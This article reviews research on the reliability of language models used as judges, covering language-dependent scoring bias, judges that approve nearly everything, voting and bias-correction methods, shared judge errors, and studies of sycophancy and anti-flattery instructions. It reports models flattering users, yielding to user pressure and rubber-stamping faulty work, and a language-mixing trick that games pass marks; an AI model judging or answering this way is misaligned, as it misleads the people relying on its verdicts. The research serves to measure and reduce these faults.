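Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, found this fault in real judges. Eight models scored the same chatbot answers in 23 languages, using professional translations. All eight gave significantly different scores to different languages. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic generally got the highest scores, while English, French and Italian were near the bottom. Pairwise accuracy was often above 90%, but when every language had the same pass mark, the share of answers that passed differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages.

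One reward model ranked 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs correctly, but passed 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. The gap in pass rates was smaller for two other judges, GPT-4.1-mini (14 to 20 points) and Qwen3-32B (30 to 33 points).

A separate pass mark for each language would help, but someone could get around it by mixing languages. When Zhou and colleagues put Hindi content inside English sentences, language-detection software labelled 44% of the texts as English. This raised the pass rate from 50% to 75%.

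The same problem could arise within one language. If a model scores software plans more generously than café plans, a pass mark that works for one will fail for the other, and comparing plans only within each group won't reveal the problem.

### Why high accuracy can hide a judge that approves everything

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) studied model judges that rarely reject anything. Fourteen models wrote comments on 366 faulty Python programs by school students, and the same 14 models then judged whether each comment was valid. Human experts also labelled every comment written by six of the models. About 7.5% of these comments were invalid because they were wrong or referred to code that didn't exist.

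Most judges approved over 96% of the valid comments but caught less than 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most, at 53.5%, but it also approved the fewest valid comments (83.8%).

Overall accuracy hides this fault. Suppose a judge approves 96% of good items and catches 25% of bad ones. If 75 out of 1,000 items are bad, the judge correctly approves 888 of the 925 good items and catches about 19 of the bad ones, so it is right 90.7% of the time. A judge that approved every item would be right 92.5% of the time.

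The table shows how the same judge would do if bad items were more common.

| Share of items that are bad | Judge's accuracy | Accuracy of approving everything | Share of approved items that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 90.7% | 92.5% | 94.0% |
| 50% | 60.5% | 50% | 56.1% |
| 80% | 39.2% | 20% | 24.2% |

In every row, the judge's approval raises the chance that an item is good by only a few percentage points. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, the team's own summary, calls this "rubber-stamping". If most business plans are poor, the last row is probably closest to a founder's situation.

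### Majority votes and vetoes

Jain and colleagues first tried combining the judges to estimate what share of each model's comments was valid. The worst estimate by a single judge was 75.2% when the true figure was 92.8%, an error of 17.6 percentage points, so that judge seems to have been too harsh. A majority vote reduced the largest error only to 14.8 points.

Much of the remaining error came from formatting. Of the judges' answers, 9.7% were missing or unusable, and because the majority rule required eight approvals out of 14, each one counted against the comment. After the researchers repaired most of these answers, the largest error fell to 4.8 points, but the majority still caught only 19.2% of invalid comments.

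A minority veto, which rejected a comment if at least four of the 14 judges marked it invalid, did better. It reduced the largest error to 2.8 points and worked nearly as well without the repairs. The researchers needed human labels to find that four was the best number.

The veto is better at estimating the share of valid comments than at identifying the invalid ones. It approved 95.5% of valid comments and caught 30.9% of invalid ones. Out of 1,000 comments, of which 92.5% were valid, it would reject about 42 valid ones and approve about 52 invalid ones. These mistakes nearly cancel out, so its overall approval rate would be 93.5%, close to the true share of valid comments. But about two thirds of the comments it rejected would be valid.

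No voting rule could have caught every invalid comment, because all 14 judges had approved more than a quarter of them.

### Correcting each judge's bias

The most accurate method estimated how often each judge made each kind of mistake. It used this relationship:

share approved = g × a + (1 − g) × (1 − c)

Here *g* is the true share of valid comments, *a* is the share of valid comments that the judge approves, and *c* is the share of invalid comments that it rejects. The judge in the example approves 94.4% of all comments, with *a* at 0.96 and *c* at 0.25. Solving for *g* gives (0.944 − 0.75) / (0.96 − 0.75), or about 92.5%, which matches the true share.

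Because this calculation divides by 0.21, an error of one point in the share approved changes the estimate of *g* by almost five. Jain and colleagues therefore fitted the values for all 14 judges and all 14 comment-writing models together, using human labels to keep the estimates realistic. Without labels, the largest error was 15.8 points. Labels for one model's comments made the method about as accurate as the veto, and labels for five models reduced the error to 1.2 points.

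The improvement from 2.8 to 1.2 may be partly due to how the researchers measured it. They used five of the six labelled sets for fitting and the remaining one for testing. The 1.2 seems to be the average error over six such tests, while the 2.8 is the largest of six errors.

The method also assumes that a judge catches the same share of invalid comments whichever model wrote them. Like any correction to an average, it can show that 7% of a model's comments are wrong but not which ones. That helps a company choose between models, but it doesn't help someone asking about one business plan tell which comments are wrong.

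### Errors that judges share

Because models tend to make the same mistakes, a panel is worth fewer independent judges than it contains. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the errors of nine judges correlated at 0.391 on average, which gives:

effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

With the same correlation, even a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, and when a panel is unanimous, there is no disagreement to reveal such mistakes.

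Judges can also agree for reasons unrelated to quality. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, had three judges score the work of 32 models. The judges ranked the models almost identically (a correlation of 0.99) but agreed less about individual answers (0.72). Sharing the structure of a scoring guide was enough to produce 62% of their total agreement. The judges were least consistent on the best answers.

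Model judges may agree with a model's description of itself more than people do. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared the models' ratings of their own usual behaviour with ratings of their writing by 151 people and three model judges. On responsiveness, which includes adapting to the user and engaging with the request, the models' self-ratings correlated at 0.53 with the model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. Correcting for measurement noise raised the correlation with people's ratings only to 0.26.

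Checking the self-descriptions only against model judges would have made them seem fairly accurate. Having each model rated only by judges from other companies didn't prevent this problem.

Contreras calls the result suggestive, because it involves only 25 models and the gap was clear on only one of five traits. The judges were still somewhat useful, since their ratings of responsiveness correlated at 0.59 with people's. But their ratings of wordiness followed the number of words much more closely than people's did (0.87 against 0.44). Three judges that all rate wordiness by length will agree with each other about which answers are too wordy, even when people disagree with them.

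### Changing the question

Users can also change what they ask, most simply by not saying that the work is theirs. This would remove the 2 points that Judge C added for owners.

Tests with factual questions suggest that users should hide opinions of the work too. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) asked four recent models questions they could answer correctly, but added support for a wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the user supported it than when a neutral third party did. An apparently credible source influenced them much more than either. Telling a model that an investor loves a plan may therefore bias it more than saying "this is my plan".

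Telling the models that the user wouldn't see the reply made little difference. *SyPS* (2026) found that models' answers shifted when users sounded confident or distressed, or seemed to want validation.

Comparing items side by side avoids some problems with scores, as it did for research hypotheses. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a study of Indian languages in which agreement between models and people, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.49 for comparisons and 0.31 for separate scores. Some of that gap may come from the different answer scales. Even so, a comparison can't show whether either item is good.

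*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared several ways of asking for a judgement, using five models from 2024 and 2025. One set of test questions consisted of ordinary chatbot requests, and the other contained trick pairs of answers in which the worse one had some superficial appeal. The table shows how often two of the models agreed with the human labels.

| Method | Claude Sonnet 4, ordinary | Claude Sonnet 4, trick | GPT-4o, ordinary | GPT-4o, trick |
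|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple request | 58.0% | 74.0% | 65.0% | 73.4% |
| Ask twice, reversing the order | 58.8% | 70.0% | 66.5% | 62.3% |
| Score five criteria | 60.0% | 74.0% | 64.0% | 71.9% |
| Analyse step by step first | 65.2% | 87.0% | 65.4% | 76.4% |
| All three together | 69.5% | 78.0% | 65.7% | 65.3% |

Step-by-step analysis was the safest choice, though it barely helped GPT-4o on ordinary questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash with all three methods had the best result on these questions, at 71%.

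All five models did worse on the trick pairs when asked in both orders, because Soumik counted a tie whenever a model changed its choice. These pairs have a clear winner, so a tie is always wrong, but a model that changed its choice would have had some chance of being right if asked only once. On ordinary questions, where people sometimes called a tie, this rule did less harm and sometimes helped.

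None of the methods reliably removed some models' preference for longer answers. Formatting was a bigger problem. When two answers had the same content, four of the five models chose the one with headings and bullet points 73–97% of the time, while two human raters chose it 57% of the time on average. Removing the formatting before asking a model to judge is a simple precaution.

### Asking for faults and evidence

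Asking for faults first gives the user something to check, but it doesn't guarantee a sound verdict. The Singapore judges had to identify the mistakes in each student's program and write an analysis of every comment before judging it, but they missed most of the invalid comments. GPT-5-mini also kept overrating weak papers when researchers told it to look hard for weaknesses.

Models can also report faults that aren't there. When Langfeldt and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the abstract of an article, it sometimes criticised the article for omitting details that were in the full text. In one case, it suggested improvements to an article while giving it the top score. A model's criticism, like its praise, is therefore weak evidence of a work's quality.

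It is better to ask the model to quote the passage behind each criticism, so that the user can check whether the passage supports it, and to explain what would change its verdict. Giving the model actual results is better still. GPT-5-mini rated the typists accurately because it had their scores.

### Instructions against flattery

A direct instruction can greatly reduce flattery, even in recent models. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in conversations where a simulated user sent five messages and often pushed for a particular answer. A model failed if it gave in without good reason, praised too much or otherwise favoured the user's view. With ordinary instructions, the models failed in 26% to 64% of the conversations. The researchers designed the conversations to be difficult, so these aren't everyday rates.

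Telling the models to put accuracy first reduced failures from 27.4% to 3.1% for GPT-6 Astra and from 64.4% to 7.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. But it also made their replies colder. In a separate set of conversations, the rate at which Gemini ignored or misrepresented what users had said about their feelings and circumstances rose from 5.5% to 41.8%.

An instruction that asked for both accuracy and appropriate warmth mostly avoided this problem. It cut flattery failures by about half or more in the four models tested, without making them colder. Pulipaka and colleagues had adjusted the instruction to do well on their own test, so it may work less well elsewhere.

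Of the failures, 94% came after the model's first reply, partly because the simulated users increased the pressure as they went on. The pattern is still a good reason to give the first verdict more weight than one that follows an argument.

Shapira and colleagues found that instructing models not to defer to the user also made them less likely to accept suggestions from credible sources, and the two effects were closely correlated (0.87). Similarly, the model that accepted fewer suggestions from users also accepted fewer from credible sources. Claude Opus 5 accepted users' suggestions 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When a credible source made the suggestion, Opus accepted it only 27% of the time and Sonnet 98%. Half of these suggestions were correct.

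Pulipaka and colleagues, by contrast, never saw a model keep its answer when the user gave it good evidence against it. This may be because their users supplied actual evidence, such as a verified message, while Shapira and colleagues mostly told the models that a reliable source supported an answer. A founder who wants to challenge a criticism should therefore show the model the sales figures rather than say that an expert disagrees.

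Neither study tested whether the instructions made models better at telling good plans from bad ones, so the instructions might only have made the models less positive about all plans.

### How much human checking is enough?

Most of these corrections depend on human judgements. People have to supply the scores used to calculate an offset, and the labels used to choose a veto rule or estimate a judge's mistakes. The reward models that predicted scientists' preferences also needed thousands of ratings from scientists. In the Singapore study, labelling five models' comments took about 200 hours.

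A smaller check can be useful if it includes enough bad items. If 7.5% of items are bad, a random sample of 200 contains only about 15 bad ones. A judge that catches four of those could have a true catch rate from about 8% to 55%. If the user instead collects 100 items known to be bad and the judge catches 25, the plausible range is about 17% to 35%. The user also needs some good items to check that the judge doesn't reject everything.

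When people disagree, checking a model's verdict takes more than one human rater. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) recommends grouping items by how much people agree about them, then comparing the model with a person whose ratings aren't part of the group's verdict. If the model matches the majority on 65% of disputed items and that person matches it on only 60%, the model's result is better than it may look on its own.

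The human judgements also need to be recent and cover the same kind of work. An offset calculated from essays may be wrong for business plans, and one calculated for last year's model may be wrong for its replacement. Methods that can be used without human labels, such as reversing the order, still need them for testing. Soumik needed human labels to discover that reversing the order helped on one set of questions and hurt on the other.
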